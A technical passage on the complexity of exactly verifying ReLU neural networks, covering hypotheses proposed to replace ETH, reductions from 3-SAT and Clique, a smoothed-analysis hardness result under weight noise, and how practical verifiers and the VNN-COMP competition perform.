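Since October 2026, complexity theorists have proposed hypotheses to replace ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of a formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time for any ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because n · log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε.

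Many bounds, including one in terms of the neuron count, carry over from ETH to SH with a slightly smaller exponent. Sälzer and Lange's reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and q clauses into a network with k = 2n + q hidden neurons. Under SH, therefore, no algorithm can solve exact verification in 2^(k^0.99) · poly(N) time.

However, SH does not restore the bound of N^(o(d)), because an FPT algorithm for Clique whose factor f(p) grows very fast would yield only a slightly subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which SH permits.

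Another proposal by Szeider, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, would restore it. The k in its name is the side length of a grid, written r here because k already denotes the neuron count. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose vertices form an r × r grid has a clique with one vertex in each row. Trying all choices takes about r^r = 2^(r log r) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves this in 2^(o(r log r)) steps. Molter reports that Szeider proved that the hypothesis rules out f(p) · n^(o(p)) time for Clique.

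As in the grouping of clauses, the proof divides the rows into p groups and creates a vertex for each clique with one member in every row of a group. Each group has at most r^(r/p) vertices, so an algorithm whose running time is the number of vertices to the power εp would take about r^(εr) steps. Combined with the reductions to networks, the hypothesis therefore implies that neither positivity nor the training of a single ReLU has an N^(o(d)) algorithm.

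This hypothesis assumes something that used to follow from ETH, so it offers little independent evidence. The new algorithms have not refuted it so far. However, OpenAI's method beats exhaustive search on the grid if the number of pairs of rows containing non-neighbours grows more slowly than r · √(log r). This is a small fraction of all pairs. For r = 65,536, r · √(log r) is 262,144, while the grid has about 2.1 billion pairs of rows.

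Researchers have also found faster algorithms for Clique. The standard method lists the cliques with p/3 vertices and uses matrix multiplication to find three that together form a clique with p vertices. It takes about n^(ωp/3) time, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. In November 2026 Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted the conjecture that this running time is optimal. Brunner and colleagues note that the faster algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent for the grid problem. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refute similar conjectures for hypergraphs. Such a saving changes the exponent from p to, say, 0.7p, which still grows in proportion to p. It would not speed up verification either, because the reduction turns Clique into a network problem and not the reverse.

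For the neuron count, the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] is enough to show that trying all on/off markings of the neurons is close to optimal. Molter recovers many older ETH bounds for graph problems by encoding the choice of a clique in few bits. The following reduction applies that idea to networks and does not come from a published paper.

Give each of the n vertices a binary code of log n bits, and let the network have one input for each bit of the p selected vertices. The polyhedron P restricts every input to the interval from 0 to 1. For each pair of vertices that are not neighbours, further inequalities exclude their codes. Suppose p = 2 and the graph is a path of four vertices with codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its two ends are not neighbours, so one inequality is

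x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) + (1 − x₄) ≥ 1,

which excludes the input (0, 0, 1, 1). Others exclude choosing the same vertex twice. Let

f(x) = 2 · (the sum of max(0, xᵢ − ½)) − max(0, the sum of the xᵢ).

On P, f is minus the total distance of the inputs from their nearest values in {0, 1}. If the graph has a clique of p vertices, its code lies in P and gives f = 0, as (0, 0, 0, 1) does in the example. If it has no such clique, rounding any point of P to 0s and 1s gives a code that violates one of the inequalities defining P. The terms on the left of that inequality add up to at least 1 before rounding and all round to 0, so the total distance is at least 1. Hence f is at most −1 everywhere on P.

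The network has k = p · log n + 1 hidden neurons. Suppose a verifier ran in 2^(k/log k) · poly(N) time. If log k is at least p, then k/log k is at most k/p, so the exponential factor is at most 2n. If log k is less than p, then k is less than 2^p, so the factor depends only on p. Clique would therefore be FPT. The bound for the neuron count thus holds even if ETH is false, provided that FPT ≠ W[1]. It does not rule out constant-factor savings in the exponent, such as 2^(k/100).

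### Hard instances with random noise

Even if all the unproven assumptions hold, one can object that the hard networks are contrived. Their weights are chosen exactly so that the outputs of three neurons add up to a spike and cancel everywhere else. No training procedure would produce such a network, and a small random change to the weights might destroy whatever makes it hard.

Smoothed analysis tests this idea. It takes an instance chosen by an adversary, adds random noise to its numbers, and measures the average running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its exponential worst-case running time.

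Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to exact verification in July 2026. This model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, clips each result to the range from −2 to 2, and rounds it to a multiple of 2^−B, where B is the bit length of the numbers in the instance. The input box and the output threshold do not change. The verifier must still answer correctly for every network, but its running time only has to be polynomial on average.

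Soltanalian proves that no such verifier exists for all base networks unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small error probability. Few researchers expect NP to be contained in BPP. The result already holds for σ = 2^−11, about 0.0005, regardless of network size. It holds even when the base networks have only one hidden layer, at most three inputs per neuron, and original weights and biases between −1 and 1.

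The proof needs a reduction whose yes and no cases are far apart. By a theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian's network has one input for each variable and four neurons for each clause. If a, b and c are the values of the clause's three literals, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neurons contribute

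⅔ · (max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, c − ½)) − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

This is ⅓ − 0 = ⅓ with one true literal, 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ with three, and 0 with none. Each satisfied clause therefore adds ⅓, and rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. For q clauses, the maximum is q/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3q in the other case. A threshold halfway between these two values is q/60 from each.

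The number of noisy weights also grows in proportion to q. For 6,000 clauses, the margin is 100, while Soltanalian's bound on the average total effect of the noise is about 54. Large deviations from this average are unlikely, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−q/8). The reduction uses at least 64 clauses, so this probability is below 0.04%. A fast verifier would therefore give a randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The algorithm would build the network, add the noise, run the verifier and stop it if it takes much longer than its average time.

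Soltanalian also tested the effect of noise on products of small blocks, each with three inputs and 32 neurons. At σ = 0.042, which is 86 times the noise level in the theorem, the correct answer stayed the same in 69.5% of cases for one block and in 99.1% for 128 blocks. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maxima systematically to one side, and adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100%.

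The proof depends on a margin that grows with the network. In a comparison where only one block contributed to the margin, the noise allowed by the proof's bound fell from about 0.001 to 0.000008 as the number of blocks rose from 1 to 128. The clique network for few inputs also lacks a growing margin. Its maximum is either 1 or at most 0, whatever the size of the graph, so Soltanalian's proof does not show that W[1]-hardness in d survives a fixed amount of noise.

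The narrow networks are even more sensitive to weight errors. In the Subset Sum construction with 60 weights, one running value can reach 2^59. An error of 0.0005 in a weight of 1 that multiplies this value would change the result by almost 3 × 10^14. Fixed noise therefore breaks that construction, although other narrow networks might remain hard.

The theorem concerns the worst base network, so it implies little about trained networks. Soltanalian notes that it does not rule out polynomial-time verification when the input dimension is fixed, when few neurons can switch within the input set, or when training produces large margins.

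### Verifiers in practice

Verifiers often run much faster than the worst-case bounds suggest. For the ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, the slower of the two proofs described earlier took about four hours. In that time, a brute-force search solving a thousand linear programs a second could try all the markings of only about 24 neurons.

The annual verification competition compares tools more broadly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost. Teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which made it harder to tune a tool to particular instances. Soltanalian cites the competition as evidence of continuing progress, but also of large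 differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, which show that some family of instances is difficult, not that the particular networks and input sets in a benchmark are. When the inputs are confined to a small box, often only a few neurons can switch between active and inactive. A verifier can identify many of the others with little computation by calculating, layer by layer, an interval that contains each neuron's weighted sum and checking whether it excludes zero. If 20 of 10,000 neurons remain undecided, there are at most 2^20 (about a million) cases to check.
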